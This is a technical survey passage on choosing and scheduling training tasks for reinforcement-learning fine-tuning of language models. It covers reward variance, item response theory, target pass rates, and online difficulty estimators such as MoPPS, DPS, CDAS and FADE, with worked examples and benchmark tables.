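Item information, a²·p(1 − p), is this slope times the discrimination, a. Rasch's model sets a = 1 for every item, so the information equals the reward variance, p(1 − p). An adaptive test and a curriculum that selects for reward variance would then rank a pool of tasks in the same order, with tasks at p = 0.5 first.

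*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same formula for people who compare two responses, with attentiveness in place of discrimination. It also shows that one comparison can't separate attentiveness from the difference in quality between the responses. For the same reason, a single answer can't reveal both a student's ability and an item's discrimination, so examiners have to calibrate items first.

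### Why reward variance limits learning

When a policy takes one small gradient step on a single task, its pass rate p on that task rises by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on how strongly the rollouts respond to changes in the policy's parameters.

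For an algorithm that subtracts the pass rate p from each reward, the proof is short. A rollout's *score* is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely, and the gradient is the average of (reward − p) times the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of that average can't exceed the mean square of (reward − p), which is p(1 − p), times the mean squared length of the scores. Foster and colleagues also cover algorithms that give each token its own advantage, assuming that certain products of the advantages and scores at different tokens are uncorrelated.

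GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this result. Foster and colleagues point out that it removes p(1 − p) from the limit on the size of the update. But the limit on improvement still depends on the pass rate p, because the division only lengthens the step by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which leaves that limit proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At a pass rate of 99%, the limit on improvement is 20% of its maximum with the division and 4% without it.

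*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar ceiling from the Cramér–Rao bound, which statisticians also use to analyse tests. The bound gives the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have, given the available information. Li, Sun and colleagues treat the reward of one rollout as an unbiased estimate of the pass rate p, and look for the best small step when a penalty of strength β discourages large changes in behaviour. This step gains at most p(1 − p)/(2β). In their derivation each task gets its own ideal step, but a real update applies one step to all tasks, so it usually gains less.

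These ceilings prove that tasks with pass rates near 0 or 1 can't teach much in one step, but not that tasks near one half teach a lot. *MMR1* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, addresses this gap with a proof that expected improvement is at least proportional to reward variance. But the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the reward variance, which is nearly the conclusion itself. *MMR1* describes this as a mild consequence of another assumption, that every change in the parameters affects the policy's output. It doesn't follow, because the reward may vary for reasons unrelated to the changes the policy can make.

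Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, instead relate reward variance to the distance between the initial policy and the optimal one. Their optimal policy maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the initial policy. They state that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the initial policy's chance of solving the task. If the initial policy always or never solves a task, the divergence is zero, because all its answers earn the same reward.

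This bound is an approximation for large β, because the proof drops terms that are negligible only when the penalty is strong. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.035, which is less than the stated minimum of 0.045. With a weaker penalty, the exact divergence peaks at harder tasks, at p = 0.42 for β = 1 and p = 0.10 for β = 0.1. A large divergence doesn't imply fast progress, although Bae and colleagues interpret it as a measure of expected improvement. A policy that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has much to improve but will rarely sample the successes it needs to learn from.

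*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists four quantities that peak when half the rollouts succeed: the unpredictability of the reward, the chance of a mixed group, the total squared advantage, and the number of ways to pair a success with a failure. In a group of eight rollouts, four successes allow 16 such pairs, two allow 12 and one allows 7. The agreement among the four quantities is little stronger as evidence than any one of them alone, because they all treat successes and failures symmetrically, and any symmetric measure with a single peak must peak at one half. Zhu and colleagues describe 50% as a target for the reward signal, not as the best choice for a whole curriculum.

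### What reward variance leaves out

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give an exact formula in place of a bound. Let S be the average score of the successful rollouts and F that of the failures. The gradient of the pass rate is pS. Because scores average to zero over all rollouts, pS + (1 − p)F = 0, and the gradient can be rewritten as

∇p = p(1 − p)(S − F)

Reward variance is therefore only one of two factors. The other is the gap S − F, which is large when the changes that favour successes differ clearly from those that favour failures. The gap plays the same role in this formula as the discrimination a does in dp/dθ = a·p(1 − p), although Decugis and colleagues don't use item response theory. If the gap were the same for all tasks, the gain from one step would be proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so a task with a 10% pass rate would give about an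 eighth of the gain of a task with a 50% pass rate.

The table compares reward variance, slope and information for several tasks. The last three rows are four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| Task | Pass rate | Discrimination a | Reward variance | Slope dp/dθ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Low discrimination | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
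| Rasch item | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High discrimination | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| High discrimination, mostly solved | 0.90 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Four options | 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Four options | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Four options | 0.68 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The first four tasks have the same reward variance, so a curriculum based on it would rank them equally. An adaptive test would rank the fourth far above the other three. It would even rank the mostly solved task above the Rasch item, which has nearly three times the reward variance.

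Foster and colleagues give the extreme example of asking a model whether a coin that someone has just flipped came up heads or tails. If each reward depends on a new flip, no change to the policy can raise its pass rate, and the gradient is zero on average. Yet 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, so nearly every group updates the policy in a random direction. A curriculum that selects for reward variance would keep choosing this task and adding noise to training. If the dataset instead records one fixed answer, the policy can memorise it, which raises its pass rate but teaches it nothing about other tasks.

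Guessing has a milder effect of the same kind. GRPO reinforces the reasoning that preceded a lucky guess as strongly as it does sound reasoning. On a four-option question with a pass rate of 30%, reward variance is still 84% of its maximum, but the slope is less than a quarter of its value without guessing. The slope peaks at a pass rate of 62.5%, between the peaks of reward variance and information. Guessing matters for multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks but hardly at all for problems with open numerical answers, where a random guess is almost never right.

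Hitting a pass rate of exactly 0.5 matters much less than these other differences. With groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is 83% at a pass rate of 0.2, compared with 99% at 0.5. A curriculum that aims for 0.5 and gets tasks at 0.3 loses only 16% of the reward variance. By contrast, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives sixteen times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5. But discrimination estimates are unreliable when calibrated on only one or two hundred language models, as the previous section described, so a curriculum that relied on them could favour tasks with large estimation errors.

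### Measuring an ability and teaching it

Training, unlike testing, is meant to change ability. If ability grows over time t while a task's difficulty and discrimination stay the same, the chain rule gives

dp/dt = a·p(1 − p)·dθ/dt

This follows from the model, not from an experiment. It connects discrimination to *learning progress*, the rate at which performance on a task changes. Some curricula use learning progress to choose tasks. If ability grows by 0.1, the pass rate on a task currently at 50% rises by about 5 percentage points when a = 2, but by only about 1.25 points when a = 0.5. The pass rate on a Rasch item at 90% rises by about 0.9 points.

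The formula describes where an increase in ability will show, but it doesn't identify which task caused the increase, because item response theory has no parameter for what someone learns from a question. A question about an obscure theorem may discriminate well because strong models tend to know the theorem, yet practising the question may teach only that theorem. Practising a first exercise in a new technique could make a whole family of problems solvable, even if the exercise discriminates poorly because no existing model knows the technique.

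Applying Decugis and colleagues' formula to two tasks makes this difference precise. If the policy takes one small gradient step on task x, the pass rate on another task y changes by approximately

learning rate × pₓ(1 − pₓ) × p_y(1 − p_y) × (gapₓ · gap_y)

The last term is the dot product of the two tasks' gaps S − F. It is positive if the tasks require similar changes to the policy, zero if the changes are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. If the policy has a single ability, the term is the product of the two tasks' discriminations. Practice on any task would then help on all others, and highly discriminating tasks near a 50% pass rate would be good for training as well as testing. The case for choosing training tasks by item information therefore depends heavily on whether a single ability describes the policy well.

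Some evidence suggests that training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others. Decugis and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks. Its pass rate rose from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never seen, and from 44% to 74% on the tasks it trained on. Most of the improvement on a task therefore seems to come from training on other tasks.

However, the gains weren't uniform. Under Rasch's model, growing ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), on every task. Decugis and colleagues fitted a looser version, in which the new log-odds equal a common shift, plus a multiple of the old log-odds, plus noise. In Rasch's model, the multiple is 1 and there is no noise. With Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiple was 1.23, so easier tasks improved more. For example, if the shift is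 1, a task with a 12% pass rate rises to 19%, instead of 27% under Rasch's model. The noise also grew with the shift, and some tasks gained nothing.

Training on one task can also make a policy worse at another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of solution strategies that it applies to all tasks. Suppose the policy uses two strategies equally often. The first solves task A 90% of the time and task B 10% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Both tasks then have a pass rate of 50% and maximal reward variance. If training on A raises the use of the first strategy to 60%, A's pass rate rises to 58% and B's falls to 42%. The paper proves that in this idealised model, once strategies have specialised in this way, every update that raises the average pass rate must lower the pass rate on some task. A real policy can learn to recognise which strategy suits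 which task, so the proof doesn't show that every such update to a real policy makes it worse at some task.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that when a test measures one ability, the most informative item is also the one that should reduce uncertainty most. When a test measures several abilities, information becomes a matrix, and the examiner has to decide which uncertainties matter. Designing a curriculum involves a similar decision about which abilities to improve. As Foster and colleagues note, reward variance doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, which may depend, for instance, on whether the question resembles the tasks the policy will later face.

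Tasks with similar pass rates behave differently in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) groups tasks by their current success rate, leaves out those with zero variance, and still finds very different learning dynamics within each group. In *TopoCurate*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the structure of the rollouts. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent has to check whether an order has shipped before changing it. Rollouts succeed if the agent respects the order's status and fail otherwise. Because the reward depends on one identifiable decision, it should give a clearer signal than the reward from a task with the same pass rate whose failures have no common cause.

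Foster and colleagues also found that high reward variance doesn't guarantee progress. They continued training Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, on problems from the same dataset that still had high reward variance. Such problems were easy to find, but performance barely improved. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, started to overfit, or forgotten old problems as it learned new ones. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter model reached nearly 95% accuracy on its grade-school training problems but stayed below 60% on test problems. Selecting for reward variance made training accuracy rise faster but didn't change the ratio between training and test accuracy.

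These results contrast with the strong transfer that Decugis and colleagues observed. The experiments differ in model size, data and type of task, so we can't tell which of these matters most. But they show that a rising pass rate on the selected tasks is poor evidence of general improvement.

### Targets other than 50%

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived a higher target accuracy for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In their model, each stimulus has a signal strength, which the learner perceives with random noise. Learning reduces the noise, or equivalently increases the learner's precision. If the noise follows a normal distribution, accuracy is Φ(x), where x is signal strength times precision and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A small gain in precision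 raises accuracy most at x = 1, where accuracy is 84%. The same gain helps little when the signal is very weak, because the learner is still almost guessing, or when it is very strong, because few errors remain.

The difference from the 50% rule arises because higher ability shifts the success curve sideways in Rasch's model but makes it steeper in Wilson and colleagues' model. The choice of curve matters less, since the best accuracy is still 82% if Rasch's logistic curve replaces the normal curve in their calculation. When a task has two possible answers, a learner can get 50% by guessing, so 50% can't be a good target. The nearest equivalent in item response theory is a three-parameter item with a guessing rate of 50%. Its success curve is steepest at a success rate of 75%, and the item is most informative at 81%.

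Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of a one-layer neural network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. All three learned fastest at an accuracy of about 85%. Adjusting the difficulty as the learner improved was also important, because precision grows with the square root of training time t at a constant error rate, but only about as fast as √(log t) with stimuli of constant difficulty and normal noise.

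The 85% figure depends on the assumed noise distribution. With two other distributions, the best accuracy was 82% and 75%. Wilson and colleagues also point out that a learner with perfect memory that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would learn equally well from the same examples in any order. Their calculation applies to gradient descent on two-way choices, one example at a time, so it gives little reason to aim for 85% when a language model writes long solutions to open-ended problems.

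Practice systems for people sometimes use high success rates for a different reason. Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, aims for about 75% because frequent failure discourages children. Under Rasch's model, a question at that success rate still provides three quarters of the maximum information. This reason for choosing easier tasks doesn't apply to training a policy, which doesn't get discouraged.

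The best pass rate also depends on what training is meant to maximise. If users can sample k answers and keep a correct one, the relevant measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is k·p(1 − p)^k times the gap S − F. For a given gap, this is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for one attempt, 20% for four and 11% for eight.

For 100 attempts, the formula gives a pass rate of about 1%, but a policy rarely succeeds on such tasks, so the updates are noisy. In practice, Decugis and colleagues got the best pass@100 on competitive programming problems with update weights that peaked at pass rates between 25% and 40%.

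## Estimating task difficulty while the policy changes

A curriculum that favours a certain range of pass rates requires an estimate of a task's pass rate before the task is selected, but the only direct way to measure it is to run rollouts on the task. This is harder with a large pool. If a pool holds 100,000 tasks and each training step uses 256 of them, uniform sampling selects each task about once every 390 steps, and the policy may have improved a lot in between. The available results are therefore few, noisy and often out of date.

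### The noise in a group of eight

The share of correct answers in a group of G rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G). With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18. Such a task produces at most two or at least six correct answers in 29% of groups, which makes it look much harder or easier than it is. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 100 rollouts per task, or ten million for the whole pool.

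The estimate becomes biased if a system keeps only the mixed groups, as DAPO's filter does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that tasks then look closer to a 50% pass rate than they are. Their result implies that the average estimate from mixed groups is (p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G):

| True pass rate | Average estimate, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
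|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mixed group of eight attempts contains at least one success, so the success rate estimated from it can't be lower than 12.5%, even for a task that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts. The group also contains at least one failure, which caps the estimate at 87.5% and makes easy tasks look harder than they are.

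Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO rewards correct answers to hard tasks too little and penalises wrong answers to easy tasks too little. This is true within mixed groups. But when unanimous groups, whose update is zero, are also counted, the average update without division by the standard deviation is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient for every task, so hard tasks aren't underweighted overall. I think the bias matters more for difficulty estimates. A tracker that records only the groups that survive the filter will overestimate the pass rates of hard tasks, so it needs to record the discarded groups too.

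### Measuring with extra rollouts

The simplest estimator runs the policy over the whole pool once before training. With eight rollouts per task, a pool of 100,000 tasks takes 800,000 rollouts, the same number used in 390 training steps. The estimates become outdated as training changes the policy. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this problem difficulty shift and reports that it grows as the policy moves away from the base model. To address it, the paper's method re-ranks only the next batch of tasks, which takes less compute than measuring the entire pool again.

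Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, measured how quickly difficulty estimates become outdated while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 150,000 problems. When difficulty was estimated only once, before training, the average error rose from 0.116 early in the run to 0.151 late in the run. Estimating it from fresh rollouts before every step kept the error near 0.05 but took about 45 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

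*SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the compute needed for fresh measurements by first generating only four to eight rollouts per task. It then completes the group, usually 16 to 64 rollouts, only for tasks that look informative, and counts the initial rollouts towards that total. But such a small initial sample misses many hard tasks, because four rollouts on a task with a 10% pass rate all fail 66% of the time.

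### Keeping a record for each task

Training produces new results at every step, and a tracker can reuse them with almost no extra computation. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker called MoPPS that stores a success count and a failure count for each task, both starting at 1. The two counts define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If a task's first group of attempts has two successes and six failures, the counts become 3 and 7, and the estimated pass rate is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

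MoPPS also discounts old results: at each visit, it moves the old counts part of the way back to their starting values before adding the new results. Suppose the same task next produces six successes and two failures. Without discounting, the counts become 9 and 9, for an estimate of 0.50. With a discount factor of one half, they become 8 and 6, for an estimate of 0.57. To choose tasks, MoPPS draws a random pass rate from each task's distribution, so it sometimes selects tasks with uncertain estimates.

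The discount applies only when the system visits a task. If 400 steps pass without a visit, the uncertainty in MoPPS's estimate for that task stays the same, although the policy has changed. Qu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but in the long run the bound is never lower than 0.5, which is the largest error possible for a predictor that always outputs 0.5.

The tracker nevertheless worked well on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition problems. With a 1.5B model, MoPPS reached an average accuracy of 51.8% on five benchmarks using 737,000 rollouts, while uniform sampling reached 48.6% with the same number. DAPO's filter reached 52.0% but needed 2.9 million rollouts. When Qu and colleagues measured the difficulty of all the tasks before training and never updated the estimates, the predictions became less accurate over time and the policy's performance fell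 late in the run.

*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of a task's next group of rollouts instead of a pass rate. The method, DPS, assigns each task one of three states: no rollout succeeds, some succeed, or all succeed. It treats training as a hidden Markov model, in which tasks move between states probabilistically and a task's state is observed only when the task is sampled.

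DPS learns these probabilities separately for each task. At first, every move is equally likely, so the predicted chance of a mixed group is one third. Observing a mixed group raises the prediction for the next step to 40%, while observing a unanimous group lowers it to 30%. DPS trains on the tasks with the highest predictions, so it would choose a task that had produced one mixed group first, then an unseen task, then a task that had produced one unanimous group. Unlike MoPPS, it discounts old evidence at every step, and its predictions for neglected tasks drift back towards one third.

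On MATH, DPS reached 52.1% accuracy with the same number of rollouts as MoPPS, and took 32 hours compared with 89 for DAPO's filter. In many of the experiments, about 90% of the tasks DPS chose gave mixed groups. Performance fell when Mao and colleagues used only the latest result, gave all past results equal weight, or used more than three states. The extra states probably hurt performance because each state then had too few observations.

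Per-task records suited these experiments because the task pool was small. The MATH runs visited each problem about 12 times on average. In a pool of 150,000 tasks, the same number of rollouts would reach fewer than two thirds of the tasks.

*Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of the policy's overall competence. Its method, CDAS, predicts success as σ(C − D), where C is competence and D is the task's difficulty, as in Rasch's model. After each visit to a task, CDAS subtracts the observed pass rate from the prediction. D is the average of these differences over all visits to the task, and C is the negative of the pool's average difficulty. CDAS then selects tasks whose difficulty is close to the policy's competence, half slightly harder and half slightly easier.

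Although its formula is similar, CDAS doesn't estimate pass rates as an IRT model would. Elo chess ratings add each prediction error to the rating, so the rating keeps moving until predictions match results. CDAS averages the errors instead, which keeps every difficulty between −1 and 1. If competence is 0, a task that the policy always solves settles at a difficulty of −0.40 and a predicted success rate of only 60%, while a task that it never solves settles at a predicted rate of 40%. A scheduler therefore can't use these predictions as pass rates, but it can still use the difficulty scores to rank tasks. Kong and colleagues report that CDAS had the best average accuracy among the methods they tested and took 57% less time per step than DAPO's filter.

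### Predicting difficulty from the text

A per-task record has no data on tasks the policy has never tried, but a learned predictor can estimate their difficulty from the tasks themselves. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), as *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes it, trains a value model to estimate the chance of success and favours tasks with estimates near 50%.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller predictor based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Its method, DEPO, trains BERT alongside the policy to predict the average reward of each group and how unlikely the question's wording is under the policy. Another training objective penalises BERT for ranking a harder task as easier, which discourages it from predicting the same average reward for every task. BERT only trains for the first 100 steps, after which the system also skips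 tasks with predicted pass rates below 0.2 or above 0.8.

With a 1.5B policy, DEPO took 530 GPU-hours and reached 39.4% average accuracy. Plain GRPO took 528 hours and reached 37.9%, while DAPO took 905 hours and reached 39.8%. With a 7B policy on the same data, DEPO beat GRPO by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues show that predicted rewards followed actual rewards during training, but a predictor can track the average reward without ranking individual tasks well.

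Predictors can also use a few fresh rollouts. DOTS, from *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), measures the difficulty of a small reference set of tasks and estimates the difficulty of the others from their similarity to it. DARE (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) updates its difficulty estimates together with the policy, much as DEPO does.

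### Sharing results between related tasks

If the policy starts solving more problems about modular arithmetic, it has probably improved on similar problems that it hasn't tried recently. The simplest way to use this is to pool results within groups of tasks, such as the difficulty bins in Koyluoglu's curriculum.

Liu and colleagues learn the groups from the tasks' text. An embedding model turns each task into a vector, and tasks with similar vectors become neighbours in a graph. The method divides the graph into 320 groups, each with a shared success rate, and updates the groups and their rates as results come in. Neighbouring tasks tend to end up in the same group, but a task can move if its results don't fit the group's rate. For tasks with past results, the final estimate is the average of the group's rate and the task's own past success rate.

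The next table shows average absolute errors in Liu and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. VIP, from *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), fits a small statistical model to recent rollouts.

| Estimator | Early error | Middle error | Late error | Extra A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts before every step | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 45.3 |
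| One pass before training | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 29.6 |
| PCL | 0.404 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 7.4 |
| VIP | 0.373 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.05 |
| MoPPS | 0.373 | 0.149 | 0.118 | – |
| Graph | 0.290 | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.12 |

In the Qwen run, the graph helped most at the start, when VIP and MoPPS had almost no results to work with. Later, VIP was the most accurate of the low-compute methods. The graph still beat MoPPS in the middle of the run, but MoPPS was slightly ahead by the end. With Llama-3.2-1B, the graph was the most accurate low-compute method at every stage. Estimating difficulty in one pass before training was more accurate than the graph over the whole Qwen run (an error of 0.135 against 0.183), even though its estimates became outdated, but it took about 250 times as much compute.

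### Item response theory in training

The graph method still stores difficulty as a success rate, which changes whenever the policy improves. Item response theory separates the policy's ability from the task's difficulty, so an estimator can update the ability without changing the difficulties.

Lalor and Yu applied this idea to supervised learning in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020). They estimated the difficulty of each training example from the answers of many models, re-estimated the learner's ability during training, and trained it only on examples whose difficulty did not exceed that ability. PUDF, a later framework in the same line of work, uses this approach to fine-tune language models. ZPD Detector (2026) also selects training data by matching difficulty to ability. Its name refers to the zone of proximal development, the psychologist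 Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do only with help.

A rule that admits every example below the learner's ability makes sense in supervised learning, where even an easy example has a correct answer to imitate. In GRPO, many of those examples would produce groups in which every response gets the same reward. The policy also changes continuously, so the estimate of its ability needs updating at every step.

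*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison et al., 2026) introduces an item response theory (IRT) model for estimating task difficulty while the policy changes. In the paper's GRPO run, pass rates lost their correlation with earlier values within about 100 steps, while the difficulty ranking of tasks within a skill remained correlated for hundreds of steps. A tracker with a single memory length can't estimate both well, because a short memory loses the ranking of rarely sampled tasks and a long one gives outdated pass rates.

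FADE predicts the log-odds of success on task i as

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = zᵢ · θ − bᵢ

The vector θ holds the policy's current ability on 32 skills, and bᵢ is the difficulty of task i. The vector zᵢ holds the task's *loadings*, which describe how strongly success depends on each skill, much like discrimination in a test of several abilities. Ordinary IRT estimates loadings from answers, but FADE computes them from the task's text before training, by reducing an embedding of the text to its 32 main directions of variation and rescaling them.

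Because the policy's ability θ changes quickly, FADE multiplies its old estimate of θ by 0.82 before each step and increases the uncertainty. It updates its estimate of a task's difficulty only when the policy tries that task, and discounts the evidence behind that estimate by just 1.5% per visit.

### One FADE update

After a batch, FADE has s successes from n rollouts on each task it tried. It converts this count into an approximate measurement of the log-odds, (s − n/2)/ω, with variance 1/ω. The weight is

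ω = n × tanh(c/2)/(2c)

where c is the absolute value of the predicted log-odds. At a predicted pass rate of 50%, eight rollouts have a weight of 2. At 95%, they have a weight of 1.2, which limits how far a surprising result can move the estimates. The formula comes from the Pólya–Gamma method, which turns the statistics of repeated successes and failures into those of a normal distribution.

Part of any surprise may come from an inaccurate difficulty estimate. If τ² is the variance of that estimate, FADE reduces the weight to w = 1/(1/ω + τ²) before it updates the ability. Let V be the uncertainty in θ before the batch, written as a matrix of variances and covariances. Then

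V_new = (V⁻¹ + sum of wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹

θ_new = θ + V_new × (sum of wᵢrᵢzᵢ)

where rᵢ is the measured log-odds minus the predicted log-odds, and the sums run over the tasks in the batch. FADE then changes the difficulty of each of those tasks to account for part of the surprise that remains.

An example shows how this affects tasks outside the batch. Suppose there is only one skill, with an estimated ability of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The policy solves task A in six of eight rollouts. Task A has a loading of 1, an estimated difficulty of 0 and a difficulty variance of 0.5. The weight ω is 2, so the measured log-odds are (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The reduced weight w is 1, so the ability estimate rises to 1/(2 + 1) = 0.33. If the batch contains ten tasks like A with the same result, the estimate rises to 10/(2 + 10) = 0.83. The table shows the predicted pass rates without the decay before the next step or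 FADE's correction for uncertainty.

| Task | Loading | Old difficulty | Before the batch | After one task like A | After ten tasks like A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the batch) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 66% | 71% |
| B (not in the batch) | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 46% | 58% |
| C (not in the batch) | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| D (not in the batch) | −1 | 0.5 | 38% | 30% | 21% |

B's prediction rises even though the policy hasn't tried B, and FADE can update predictions this way for the entire pool after each batch. Updating the ability and the tasks in the batch takes about half a millisecond.

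Task D exposes a problem in the published design. Duncun and colleagues centre the embeddings before they compute the loadings, so each skill's loadings average zero over the pool. For any θ, the increases in predicted log-odds on some tasks exactly cancel the decreases on others. The ability vector can therefore represent improvement at algebra relative to geometry, but not improvement at everything. The model can capture general improvement only by changing the difficulties, one visited task at a time. Giving every task an extra loading of 1 would solve this by adding the single shared ability of Rasch's model. The published equations don't include such a term, and the ablations don't test a model with one shared ability.

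### How well FADE predicts pass rates

Duncun and colleagues compared the estimators on a recorded GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They scored predictions for 2,048 tasks against eight fresh rollouts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted and observed pass rates, so lower is better. Rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders the tasks.

| Estimator | Brier, first epoch | Brier, third epoch | Brier, whole run | Rank correlation | Extra A100-hours |
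|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.95 | 42.8 |
| Rollouts before training | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.127 | 0.78 | 28.4 |
| PCL | 0.218 | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.51 | 6.9 |
| DPS | 0.204 | 0.132 | 0.164 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| VIP | 0.196 | 0.135 | 0.160 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| CDAS | 0.179 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| FADE | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

FADE was the most accurate of the methods that need little compute throughout, and its lead was largest in the first epoch, when most tasks had at most one earlier visit. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the Brier score, was 0.34, compared with 0.40 for DPS. Some of this error comes from noise in the eight-rollout reference, but even FADE's estimates for individual tasks remain rough.

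The table's score of 0.164 for DPS is better evidence about Bayesian per-task tracking in general than about DPS itself. Duncun and colleagues describe DPS as a Beta-distribution tracker, but Mao and colleagues' method uses three states and doesn't predict a pass rate. The score of 0.073 for fresh rollouts is also too high, because two independent eight-rollout estimates of the same pass rate have an average squared difference of at most 0.0625. Either the fresh rollouts were slightly out of date or the calculation differed from the description.

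The ablations support separating ability from difficulty and show how much the results depend on the text embeddings. The accuracy column gives the average across five benchmarks when GVM uses each version. GVM is a scheduler that gives more rollouts to tasks with high estimated reward variance.

| Version of FADE | Brier score | Rank correlation | Accuracy with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.118 | 0.82 | 45.5% |
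| Same memory for ability and difficulty | 0.142 | 0.74 | 43.9% |
| No task difficulties | 0.139 | 0.71 | 44.1% |
| No skills | 0.161 | 0.65 | 43.4% |
| Random loadings | 0.158 | 0.66 | 43.5% |
| Loadings from word counts | 0.144 | 0.71 | 43.8% |

Random loadings are hardly better than no skills, so FADE's advantage comes from embeddings that group tasks usefully. Three modern embedding models gave nearly identical results, while simple word counts recovered only about 40% of the improvement in the Brier score. All these tests used mathematics problems. Duncun and colleagues acknowledge that FADE would work less well on short puzzles whose wording doesn't reveal their difficulty, because the loadings would explain less and the estimator would have to wait for direct visits.

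### Whether better estimates improve training

Duncun and colleagues put FADE into four existing schedulers and trained two small models on a pool of 150,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. GRESO is a scheduler that skips tasks based on their past rewards. The "best rival" is the strongest other replacement estimator tested in the same scheduler.

| Scheduler | Qwen 1.5B, original | Best rival | FADE | Llama 1B, original | Best rival | FADE |
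|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO filter | 38.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| PCL | 35.0% | 36.7% | 37.9% | 13.4% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| GRESO | 39.1% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| GVM | 42.7% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 12.3% | 13.4% | 14.1% |

FADE improved on the original estimators by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points and on the best rival by 0.6 to 1.5. The standard deviations over three training seeds were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the consistent improvement. The choice of scheduler mattered more on Qwen, where the original versions differed by up to 7.7 points. PCL's original version did worse than uniform sampling, which reached 37.0%.

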